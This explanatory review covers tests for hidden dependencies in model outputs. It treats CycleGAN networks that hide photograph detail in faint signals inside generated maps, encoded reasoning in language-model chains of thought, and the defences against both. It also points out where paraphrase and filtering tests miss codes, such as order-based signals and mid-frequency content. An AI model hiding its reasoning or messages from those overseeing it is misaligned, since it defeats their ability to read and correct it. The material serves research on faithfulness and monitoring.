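# Perturbing model outputs to test whether they carry hidden dependencies

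## What the tests ask and how to read a result

Machine-learning models often produce images and text with parts that look meaningless to a person, and sometimes a later computation depends on those parts. Researchers look for such dependence by changing, deleting or regenerating a part and measuring the effect on the later computation. Banknotes are an everyday example, since many carry small yellow, green or orange circles that look like decoration but are used by photocopiers. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) explains that a colour photocopier searches the page for a fixed arrangement of five circles, each 1 mm across, and will not copy a page that contains it.

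Only some copy-blocking systems rely on the circles. *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) found that the pattern was both necessary and sufficient to block a copy on one photocopier. Image-editing programs also block banknotes, but for them the pattern was neither necessary nor sufficient, and it probably played no part. Someone who blanked out the circles and opened the scan in an image editor would still have been blocked, and might have wrongly concluded that the circles do nothing.

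An output is anything a model produces that a downstream reader later takes as input, such as a picture, a paragraph or a set of training examples. The reader may be a second network (as in the 2017 work on translated images), the same model writing its answer after its reasoning, or a new model that trains on the output. A dependency is hidden when the reader's behaviour relies on a part of the output that people consider meaningless. If altering a digit in a model's arithmetic changes its answer, the answer depends on the arithmetic, but that dependency is not hidden.

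### Some language-model terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example in which 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to choose, from five options, the share of the whole population with at least four. It writes a few sentences that multiply 0.24 by 0.3 and arrives at 7.2%. The researchers then use a fixed prompt to ask for the single most likely answer and record the probability the model gives each option. This answer probability can shift noticeably even when the top choice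 stays the same.

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. One of the models in *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) is a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family that developers trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek's much larger model, R1.

### The common form of the tests

Each test takes an output $y$, makes a changed version $T(y)$, and compares the reader's behaviour on the two:

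$$\text{effect}(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,d\big(R(x,y),\;R(x,T(y))\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is whatever else the reader receives, such as the question, $R$ is the reader's behaviour, and $d$ is a measure of difference. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many outputs and any randomness in the change. Ideally $T$ preserves everything a person would count as the meaning of $y$, so an effect above zero suggests that the reader is responding to something else in $y$. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the same formula for the special case of deletion, where the effect is the distance between a model's output on a text and its output on that text with some tokens removed.

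The choice of $d$ affects what a test can detect. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy. It defines the "load-bearing gap" as the model's accuracy with its own chain of thought minus its accuracy with a replacement chain. This gap is easy to interpret, but it can hide changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the gap is zero although twenty answers changed.

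Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, instead follow the probability of the model's original answer. Write $p$ for that probability after the original reasoning and $p'$ for the probability after the intervention. Their score for deleting the reasoning is

$$\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')}$$

The score is near zero when the intervention makes little difference and approaches 1 as $p'$ approaches zero. It can detect shifts too small to flip an answer, but it is very sensitive to small changes near certainty. A fall from 99% to 95% scores 0.67, while a fall from 30% to 10% scores only 0.31. A high score can therefore reflect a barely noticeable change in behaviour.

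A reader that samples its answers will also give different answers on two runs over unchanged text. Researchers who compare individual answers need to measure that variation first and subtract it.

### Perturbation, ablation and resampling

A perturbation changes the form of an output and is meant to preserve its meaning. For images this is usually a little added noise, and for text a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues have a separate language model reword the reasoning at the same length. Lanham and colleagues also withhold the question from the paraphrasing model, because it might otherwise improve the reasoning while rewording it.

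Ablation deletes part of an output or replaces it with uninformative content. Deleting a chain of thought tests whether the model needs one. Liu and colleagues also replace the chain of thought with reasoning about an unrelated task, using the same number of tokens, to test whether the content matters or only the presence of some text. An ablation preserves meaning only if the deleted part meant nothing to people, as with a row of dots. If deleting a readable argument changes the answer, the argument was load-bearing (its removal changed downstream behaviour), as one would hope.

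Resampling has the model write again from a chosen point many times and compares the outcomes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) keeps everything before a given sentence, lets the model continue from there, and selects the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. It then compares their final answers with those that follow the original sentence. The replacement text is on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it at that point. A handwritten sentence, or one from a different context, is generally off-policy. Resampling avoids the oddness of edited text but gives somewhat less control, because the new sentence differs in content as well as wording. This makes it poorly suited to testing whether one particular synonym matters.

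### Carrying information and using it

An output can carry information that no reader uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with pairs of small neural networks, or agents, playing simple games. In each round, both agents saw the rewards for every combination of moves, sent each other one symbol, and then moved at the same time. The rewards changed randomly each round, so a hint about the other agent's next move could be useful.

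The researchers distinguished positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which some message changes how the other agent behaves.

The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move, which is zero if an observer can learn nothing about the move from the message. By this measure the agents looked like good communicators, scoring 0.20 in games with two moves per agent and 0.54 in games with eight. The researchers then trained new agents with scrambled messages, so that whatever symbol one agent sent, the other received a random one. These agents scored 0.20 and 0.60, which is no real difference, so an agent's messages predicted its moves equally well when the other agent never received them.

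The agents trained with a working channel barely listened to messages. Lowe and colleagues held each game fixed and varied only the incoming message. In 89% of the two-move games and 99.9% of the eight-move games, their measure of the message's influence was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect.

The pattern in the messages was a by-product of the design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its move and its message, and those layers had already sorted situations by the intended move. When the researchers gave moves and messages separate networks, the pattern mostly disappeared. The messages were also redundant, since a classifier could predict an agent's move from the reward tables about as well without its message as with it.

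Even a strong statistical pattern in an output is weak evidence of a hidden dependency until somebody changes the output and observes how the reader responds. The result also depends on which reader is tested. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) base their account of steganography (hiding a message in something that looks innocent) on the difference between the information in a text and the information a given reader can use. For example, a reader that understands only English can't use the facts in a French text.

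### Using the room without reading a message

A reader can also depend on an output that carries no message. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers and compute at every token position, so thirty dots before the answer give the model thirty more positions at which to compute. Deleting the dots could make the answer worse, even though they are the same for every question and so contain no information about any particular one.

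In the terms that He and colleagues use, a longer text gives the model more width, meaning it can do more work in parallel, but no more depth. A long calculation needs depth when each step requires the result of the step before. A model gains depth only by writing a token and reading it back, and a dot that would have been there anyway carries no result to later steps.

Liu and colleagues use the term internalised reasoning for computation that a model does while producing its chain of thought but does not express in the chain. In encoded reasoning, the text holds a hidden message, carried by features such as spacing, punctuation or a private codebook. Both are hidden dependencies, but they should respond differently to the same interventions. A paraphrase of about the same length should break a code that depends on wording but keep the tokens the model can use for computation. Substituting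 unrelated text of equal length should do the same. Deleting the text removes both the code and those tokens, so a drop in performance after deletion does not by itself show which one the model relied on.

### If the reader's behaviour changes

Researchers are usually looking for cases where the change destroyed a signal that the reader was using and people could not see. Damage to ordinary content can produce the same test result. A paraphrase may drop a number or a "not", in which case the result shows only that the reader uses the text's meaning. Garcia examines a less obvious case, reasoning that ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". If an experimenter corrupts the last few steps, the reader's answer may change because it was relying on that line, regardless of which steps produced the answer. An easy precaution is to remove the answer line from both versions before comparing them.

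A replacement can also add misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates "deletion", where a model loses information, from "spoofing", where it receives information that points to the wrong input. Suppose a classifier has two possible labels and takes all its evidence from one component. If that evidence is removed, the classifier should ideally give each label a probability of one half. If it is replaced with evidence from an input with the other label, the classifier will be certain of the wrong label. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the even split gives a loss of about 0.69 and the confident error gives an infinite loss, although the component originally held the same information in both cases. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably show how much information the component held, at least when the replacement has content of its own.

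The altered output may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the reader normally receives. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting all messages to zero may make a network fail even if the messages held nothing useful. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel, instead of removing it from agents trained with it. That is often too expensive for a large language model. A cheaper check is to make an equally odd change to a part of the output that nobody suspects of carrying a hidden dependency, and see whether the reader does just as badly.

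### If nothing changes

If editing a text doesn't change the answers of the model that reads it, there may be no dependency. Before concluding this, an experimenter should know how well that model does on the question alone. Garcia requires this control before any claim about which steps matter, because if a model does as well without a chain of thought as with one, finding that edits don't change its answers is uninformative. The same model might depend heavily on its chain of thought for harder questions.

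A signal may also survive the change. Paraphrasing replaces words, but a code could depend on the order of points or the choice of examples, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve both. Anwar and colleagues count such codes among those that paraphrase tests miss. Researchers can measure how much of a signal a change destroys (the removal fraction), but only where they know what the signal is.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. The reader may have the same information from another source, as the agents did with their reward tables. A language model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues repeat their resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. The problem is simpler in Lanham and colleagues' test, where a chain of thought nearly always states its answer near the end. Paraphrasing the whole chain would preserve that answer, regardless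 of what the earlier wording contributed, so they paraphrase only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

Finally, the effect may be real but too small to show up in the number of samples the researchers took.

None of these readings can be checked against a known answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot independently observe how a model reaches its answer, and they intend each of their tests to rule out only one kind of failure. To get around this, some later researchers deliberately train a hidden dependency (a planted code) into a model and then check whether the test finds it.

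## 2017 to 2023: adding noise to translated images

In 2017 researchers began testing networks that turn one kind of picture into another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. A second network then turned the map back into a photograph. Unlike in most later settings, the map was the second network's only input, so any detail it restored but could not have guessed must have come through the map.

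### How CycleGAN works

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for translating images between two collections that have no matched pairs. Someone may have a thousand photographs and a thousand maps without knowing which belong together. For horses and zebras, true pairs do not exist.

CycleGAN trains four networks at once. A generator $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $F(x)$, and a generator $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph $G(y)$. A discriminator $D_Y$ receives real maps and maps made by $F$, and estimates which are real. Another discriminator, $D_X$, does the same for photographs. Training adjusts the discriminators to make fewer mistakes and the generators to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

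The discriminators only check that a map looks like a map. $F$ could satisfy $D_Y$ by turning every photograph into a realistic map of some other town. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a requirement that they compare to translating a sentence from English to French and back again. The round trip should return the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|G(F(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_y\,\|F(G(y))-y\|_1$$

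The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the absolute difference between two pictures, added up over all pixels. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$$

where the first two terms reward the generators for fooling the discriminators. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, and found that the reconstructed pictures closely matched the originals, including for aerial photographs and maps.

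A close match ought to be impossible for photographs and maps. Two photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof should have the same map. If $F$ gives them the same map, $G$ receives identical inputs and returns the same picture for both. Suppose a roof pixel has brightness 200 in one photograph and 100 in the other. Any value from 100 to 200 gives a total error of 100 over the two photographs, and any other value gives more, so no improvement to $G$ can bring the error below 100. But if $F$ makes the two maps slightly different, $G$ can return a different picture for each, and the error can fall to zero.

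Large differences would increase the adversarial loss, because real maps have flat areas of colour and $D_Y$ would learn to reject a map with roof textures in it. Faint differences barely increase it, and there is plenty of room for them. A 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, so using one bit of each would store 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

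### Dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on photographs outside the training set. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map CycleGAN generated from this photograph, yet $G$, the network that turns maps back into photographs, restored the dots exactly where they had been. Similar results appeared with nearly every photograph, and with other datasets.

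To see where the detail might be, they used an image-processing method that exaggerates contrast within small neighbourhoods. On a generated map it brought out a fine-grained pattern in areas that look blank, beyond anything in a real map. That alone does not show that $G$ uses the pattern, so they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured the change in the reconstruction:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\|_1$$

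This is the general effect formula from the previous section, with the map as the output, noise as the change and $G$ as the reader. $V$ compares two reconstructions with each other, not with the original photograph, so it measures how sensitive $G$ is to the noise but does not directly measure how much true detail the noise removed.

Chu and colleagues averaged $V$ over 50 photographs while varying two properties of the noise. One was its amplitude $\varepsilon$, the typical size of the change to a pixel. $V$ came close to its maximum once $\varepsilon$ reached 3/256, or three brightness levels on the usual scale of 256, a change too small for people to see. If noise this small, independent at each pixel, is enough to have this effect, whatever $G$ relies on probably also has an amplitude of only a few levels.

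The other property was smoothness, set by the spatial correlation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is zero, each pixel changes independently. As $\sigma$ grows, neighbouring pixels go up or down together, and the noise looks more like a faint, blotchy tint. $V$ dropped quickly to its minimum once $\sigma$ reached 2. Smooth noise changes each pixel's colour as much as independent noise of the same amplitude does, but it leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels nearly intact. So $G$ must depend on those small differences rather than on exact colours.

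Varying only the amplitude would have shown that $G$ is sensitive, but not what it is sensitive to. Smooth noise also serves as a control, since it is equally unlike $G$'s usual inputs but does little harm. However, this control does not show how much $G$ uses the visible map, because a model that used only the roads and parks would also be little affected by smooth noise, which amounts to a faint tint.

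Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG compression shrinks a file by discarding fine variation that people hardly notice. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a faint signal of high spatial frequency, meaning one that changes from pixel to pixel.

### Could the network just be fragile?

Changes that people cannot see often disrupt a neural network's output. An adversarial example is an input with very small changes chosen to make a network produce a wrong or arbitrary output. If $G$ is fragile in this way, noise could ruin its output even if the map held no message, so a large $V$ is by itself weak evidence of a hidden message.

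One of Chu and colleagues' experiments strengthens the objection. They picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map $y$, then adjusted the map step by step to reduce $\|G(y)-x^*\|$. For nearly any starting map, the adjusted version looked unchanged, yet $G$ produced the target from it. This shows that $G$ can produce detailed images from faint signals, but not that $F$ normally puts such signals in its maps.

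They then pointed out that the cycle loss has the same form. Training $F$ to reduce $\|G(F(x))-x\|$ amounts to training it to produce adversarial examples for $G$, with the original photograph as the target. Training also changes $G$, and as it went on, smaller changes to the input were enough to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph. Ordinary fragility would not obviously explain this. Earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another kind of image-generating network, had needed visible changes.

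*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, presents the case as collusion between networks. The word describes the outcome reasonably well, but the networks did not need to agree on anything, because both generators train on the same cycle loss and a private signal between them lowers it.

A better answer to the objection comes from an experiment with trees. Chu and colleagues took a photograph $x$ with a grass field and edited in a tree at one spot to make $x'$, and at another spot to make $x''$. They ran all three pictures through $F$ and subtracted the original map, which gave the change due to each tree:

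$$\Delta'=F(x')-F(x),\qquad \Delta''=F(x'')-F(x)$$

They then added both changes to the original map. $G$ returned a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts, although no photograph with both trees had ever gone through $F$. In symbols,

$$G(F(x)+\Delta'+\Delta'')\approx G(F(x))+dG\,\Delta'+dG\,\Delta''$$

where $dG$ is the derivative of $G$, its response to a very small change. They also scaled the changes up and down and found that the output of $G$ varied almost in proportion.

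The proportionality matters less than the content, because any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes. Random noise of a few levels garbles the reconstruction, whereas the change that $F$ makes for a tree produces a tree in the right place, a result that fragility does not predict.

The encoding is complicated, however. The change $\Delta'$ spread far beyond the tree, yet the tree still appeared when the researchers masked out the distant pixels, so $G$ did not need them. Adding $\Delta'$ to the map of a different photograph did not necessarily produce a tree, and sometimes produced artefacts, so the signal's meaning apparently depends on its surroundings. The published example also covers only one photograph. Still, together with the roof dots, which $G$ could not have obtained any other way, it is strong evidence of a hidden dependency, and much stronger than the noise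 curves alone.

### Two tests that disagree

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) looked for the same behaviour in CycleGAN and two other translation methods, UNIT and MUNIT, adding a cycle loss to MUNIT. Besides maps, they used frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto and the matching label maps, in which each category, such as road or car, has its own colour. In one example, CycleGAN coloured a car as part building and part tree, but the reconstruction still showed a perfect car.

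Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, about 10 brightness levels out of 256, destroyed such reconstructions. To compare methods, Bashkirova and colleagues measured the squared difference between the noisy and clean reconstructions at every noise level from 0 to 0.2 and took the area under the curve. They also ran the test in the opposite direction, from label map to game frame and back, where no information needs to be hidden because a game frame can visibly show everything in a label map. The error of CycleGAN and MUNIT grew in proportion to the noise in that direction, but from frame to label map and back it rose sharply and levelled off at about 0.08.

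UNIT did not fit the pattern, because it was highly sensitive to noise in both translation directions. Unless its outputs carried hidden information that it did not need, this sensitivity had another cause.

Their second test removes the hidden signal in a different way. Real label maps use a fixed palette, so they replaced each pixel of the generated map with the nearest palette colour and gave the result to $G$. If $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ stands for this replacement, the measure is the average increase in reconstruction error:

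$$RH=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|G(\lfloor F(x_i)\rfloor)-x_i\|-\|G(F(x_i))-x_i\|\Big)$$

They call it quantized reconstruction honesty, although a higher score means less honesty. A score near zero means that $G$ does equally well from the plain colours. Half of CycleGAN's training consists of turning real maps into photographs, so a map in clean palette colours, unlike a noisy one, is close to what $G$ regularly receives. This makes it harder to attribute a bad result to an off-distribution input.

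They also tried two ways of training the networks not to hide anything. In the first, they added noise to the map before $G$ received it, throughout training, so that a faint signal would no longer pay. The second added a discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is the fake. An ordinary discriminator never gets a real and a generated picture of the same scene, and this "guess loss" gives it that comparison. In the published version of the paper, Bashkirova and colleagues combined the two. Lower scores are better in both tests:

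| Training | Honesty score, game frames | Noise sensitivity, game frames | Honesty score, Google Maps | Noise sensitivity, Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| With guess loss | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| With both | 6.1 | 150.6 | −0.45 | 238.3 |

On game frames the two tests roughly agree. The large fall in noise sensitivity after training with noise is partly automatic, since a network trained on noisy maps should tolerate them whether or not it still relies on a hidden signal. The fall in the honesty score is stronger evidence, because neither defence trained the networks on palette replacement. The remaining 9.2 may mean that some hidden detail survived, but its spread is plus or minus 7.4. The guess loss did leave some hidden detail, such as road markings that still passed through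 the label map unseen.

On Google Maps, using both defences cut the honesty score from 21.8 to about zero but hardly changed noise sensitivity. $G$ probably no longer relied on a faint signal but was still fragile, though the two scores can't rule out that a signal survived the replacement, for example in which palette colour $F$ chose at the edge of a road. Someone who ran only the noise test would have concluded that the defences had failed.

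The same doubt applies to their claim that hidden signals appear even when the two collections correspond one to one, as with videos of two animated actors performing the same movements. Training with noise reduced sensitivity there from 6.5 to 1.1 and translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. But they give no honesty score for the actors, so their evidence for a hidden message is again sensitivity.

A comparison of road markings is more convincing. When Bashkirova and colleagues trained with noise, the markings in a reconstructed game frame no longer matched their positions in the original. They appeared where the network puts them when it starts from a real label map. The label map does not contain the markings, so the network was generating them again instead of recovering them from a hidden signal.

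### When training adapts to the test

Adding noise to a finished network's translated images tests whether the network depends on a hidden signal. Adding noise during training can change that dependence, because the generators can learn either to stop using the signal or to use one that survives the noise.

In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022), it is hard to tell which happened. Their $F$ gives every pixel in a street scene a score for each of 20 classes, such as road or traffic sign, and their $G$ rebuilds the photograph from the scores. They compared random Gaussian noise with quantization, which rounds each score to one of a few values, and matched the two for overall strength.

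Rounding to four values gave the best labelling. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 45.1%, compared with 39.4% without noise and 38.9% with Gaussian noise of equal strength. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt took the improvement as a sign that the hidden signal was gone. Yet the reconstructed photographs were about as good as before, at 25.30 decibels compared with 25.37 on a standard measure of closeness. One would expect them to get worse if $G$ had lost a signal it depended on.

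Rounding each score to one of four values leaves two bits per score, so the 20 scores for each pixel can hold 40 bits. A pixel of an ordinary colour photograph takes 24, so the rounded scores still had more than enough room for the whole photograph. The networks may not have used that room, but the better labelling doesn't rule out that they did. With Gaussian noise, the overlap also varied between 38.7% and 42.1% with no clear trend, even as the noise grew from barely present to a hundred times the power of the scores, so part of any difference between settings is probably chance.

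### Filtering, denoising and noise in pictures of cells

Training a program to find cell nuclei in microscope images normally requires experts to outline thousands of them by hand. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues instead drew random ellipses as a mask and had CycleGAN turn the mask into a realistic microscope image, so that each image came with its outlines. In a severe case, the mask had many nuclei and the image showed only one, but CycleGAN's second generator rebuilt the mask almost perfectly from the image. A program that trains on such pairs learns to mark nuclei where the image shows none.

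They compared three remedies, each of which altered the generated picture before the second generator received it, and only for calculating the cycle loss:

- Frequency filtering used the discrete cosine transform, the same mathematics as JPEG. It describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The filter set the finest half to zero and converted the rest back into a picture.
- Denoising used a network that somebody had already trained to remove random noise, an approach from Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, who had applied it to turning day scenes into night scenes.
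- Noise injection added Gaussian noise, as Löhdefink and Fingscheidt had done.

Utz and colleagues checked for remaining hidden signals by comparing each generated image with the mask that the second generator rebuilt from it. A nucleus that appears in the rebuilt mask but not in the image suggests a hidden signal. Ordinary CycleGAN produced several such nuclei, and some remained after denoising. The denoiser had learned to remove random noise, so a patterned signal may partly escape it. They found none with frequency filtering, and the rebuilt mask closely matched the image. Noise injection also appeared to remove the signal, but its images matched the original masks least closely and had a less realistic texture.

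None of the remedies made the image match the mask that CycleGAN had started from, and some nuclei were still missing from the image. But after a successful remedy, the same nuclei were also missing from the rebuilt mask, so the researchers could use the image and the rebuilt mask as a training pair.

They then trained a nucleus-finding program on each set of pairs and tested it on real images. A hidden signal should mainly hurt precision, the share of detected nuclei that are real. On the more varied of two datasets, precision was 74.3% with ordinary CycleGAN, 94.0% with filtering, 92.3% with denoising and 87.0% with noise. The share of real nuclei the program found hardly changed with filtering or denoising, at between 61% and 64%. With noise it dropped to 39.8% and varied widely over three runs, which suggests the noise destabilised training. Under a stricter standard for matching outlines,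 the gap between filtering and denoising widened, with precision at 85.6% and 77.3% respectively.

On the simpler dataset, ordinary CycleGAN already had a precision of 99.9% under the looser standard, and filtering lowered it to 97.9%. The researchers think the simpler pictures gave the networks less to hide. They judged what each remedy left behind by looking at examples, so they could have missed a weak signal. The precision figures support their judgement indirectly.

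### Later work on images

Chu and colleagues had suggested giving the map an extra channel where the networks could store the missing detail openly. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design. Its networks translate maps with place names into aerial photographs and back, and a photograph has no visible place for the names. *StegoGAN* provides a separate internal route for content that has no counterpart in the other kind of image, and adds noise to block the faint signal that could otherwise carry it. The noise amplitude, 0.01, comes from Chu and colleagues. It is a somewhat uncertain choice because they measured their threshold on networks trained without noise, and networks trained with noise could learn a stronger signal.

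The separate route shows roughly what the networks would otherwise have had to hide. It picked up place names, motorways and, in brain scans, tumours. For place names, it covered 81% of the area of the lettering, but only about a quarter of what it covered was lettering. Wu and colleagues also found fewer invented objects. In brain scans, the share of pixels wrongly showing a tumour fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per ten thousand.

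Whether a frequency filter removes a hidden signal depends on which frequencies carry it, and the CycleGAN work offers few direct measurements of that. Bashkirova and colleagues note that nobody can separate the hidden signal from the rest of a generated map, since no clean version of the map exists. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) studies 11 networks built to hide one image inside another, where the signal can be isolated by subtracting the clean image from the altered one. It does this for 83,050 altered images and finds that most of the networks favoured middle as well as high frequencies. A filter that removes only the finest half of the pattern could therefore leave part of such a signal in place.

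## 2023: cutting, corrupting and rewording a model's reasoning

Noise suits pictures because a slight change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. Text has no change that small, since one different word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, used several cruder edits to test chains of thought. They wanted to know whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it accurately reflected how the model reached its answer. Reasoning with a hidden dependency is unfaithful because a person who reads it misses part of what drives the answer. Reasoning can also be post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it when the answer is already determined.

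The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers had fine-tuned it with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. The researchers gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from China's civil service examination (LogiQA) and school science questions (ARC, in an easy and a challenging version). The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six.

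### Cutting the reasoning short

In the early-answering test, the researchers cut a chain after each sentence. A chain of four sentences gives five versions, from empty to complete. The model answers from each version without writing any more reasoning, and the researchers record how often this answer matches the one it gives after the complete chain. If the answers nearly always match after one sentence, the other three hardly affect the answer.

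Lanham and colleagues summarise the result as an area over the curve, or AOC. Take all chains with $n$ sentences, and let $m_n(f)$ be the share of them that already lead to the final answer when the model has only the first fraction $f$ of the text. Then

$$A_n=\int_0^1\big(1-m_n(f)\big)\,df,\qquad \text{AOC}=\sum_n w_n A_n$$

where $w_n$ is the share of chains that have $n$ sentences. Suppose that four-sentence chains match 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 60% and 80% after one, two and three sentences, and always when complete. Joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.35 above the curve. A model that never changes its answer scores zero.

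| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
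| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | 0.77 |

The reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, but more than 60% on AQuA. On AQuA, the match with the original answers stayed low until the last two sentences of reasoning. LogiQA has the second-highest score, although reasoning raised its accuracy by only one point, because many answers changed but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

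The scores also depend on the model. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate experiment with addition problems, reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it cannot do the task without it.

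### Adding a mistake

For their second test, Lanham and colleagues had a model without the human-feedback training write a faulty version of one sentence in the reasoning. They kept the original reasoning up to that point, inserted the faulty sentence, and let the original model continue and answer. In the television example, the faulty sentence changes the share of owners with at least four sets from 24% to 20%. The model then calculates 6%, which is not among the options, and chooses 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly nearer.

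Every set of questions scores higher on the added-mistakes test than on the early-answering test. Part of the difference may be sampling variation, because the model generates the rest of its reasoning again. But about a fifth of the sentences meant to be faulty may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would lower the score.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret here because the model may have ignored its reasoning or corrected the error later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes another possibility, that a model confident from the start may do better to return to its first answer than to follow a flawed argument. A model that does this still uses its reasoning when the reasoning is sound.

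Cutting a model's reasoning and adding mistakes to it both change its meaning, so neither test can reveal a hidden code by itself. The tests are still a useful first step, because if the model gives the same answer without any reasoning, a code in the reasoning can have little effect on that answer.

### Rewording the beginning

The third test was for encoded reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues thought training might encourage in two ways. Rewarding correct answers but penalising length could lead a model to pack information into its phrasing. Discouraging certain content could lead it to disguise that content.

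The researchers told a model to reword the first sentence of a chain of reasoning, then the first two, and so on, without changing the information conveyed. Each time, the model that wrote the chain continued from the reworded beginning and then answered.

If the wording of the reasoning carries a code, the test should reveal it in how the answers change as the reworded part grows. If the answer depends on the content, a longer reworded beginning still gives the model more of the argument, so it should return to its original answer more often. If the answer depends on the exact wording, the paraphrase destroys the message so far, and the model has to reconstruct the lost reasoning in whatever it writes next. A longer reworded beginning then gives no advantage and leaves less of the chain in which to recover, so the rate of return to the original answer should stay flat or fall.

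Lanham and colleagues found a smooth rise for most question sets and chain lengths, except in six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA, where the curve was somewhat flatter over the early sentences. A code could cause this, but algebra solutions also often begin by restating the problem, and keeping those sentences does little to determine the answer, however they are worded. Having the model continue from both the original and the reworded beginnings would help distinguish these explanations, because any gap between the two curves would come from the rewording.

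Their main evidence was that accuracy was about the same with paraphrased reasoning as with the original for almost every question set and reasoning length. They concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to carry information responsible for the benefit of reasoning, and that any information encoded in the phrasing on AQuA or LogiQA was not an important source of that benefit.

That conclusion rests mostly on AQuA. If a code supplied the whole benefit of reasoning, destroying it should lower accuracy by about 15 points on AQuA, but by less than five on any other dataset and not at all on HellaSwag, where reasoning made the model worse. A code that supplied only part of the benefit would be even harder to detect.

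The paraphraser appears to have been the same 175-billion-parameter model, and nobody measured how much of a hidden code its paraphrases would remove. In the published example, the paraphrase changes one sentence about light and sound waves only by dropping a comma. It also keeps the facts in roughly the same order, so a code based on order could survive.

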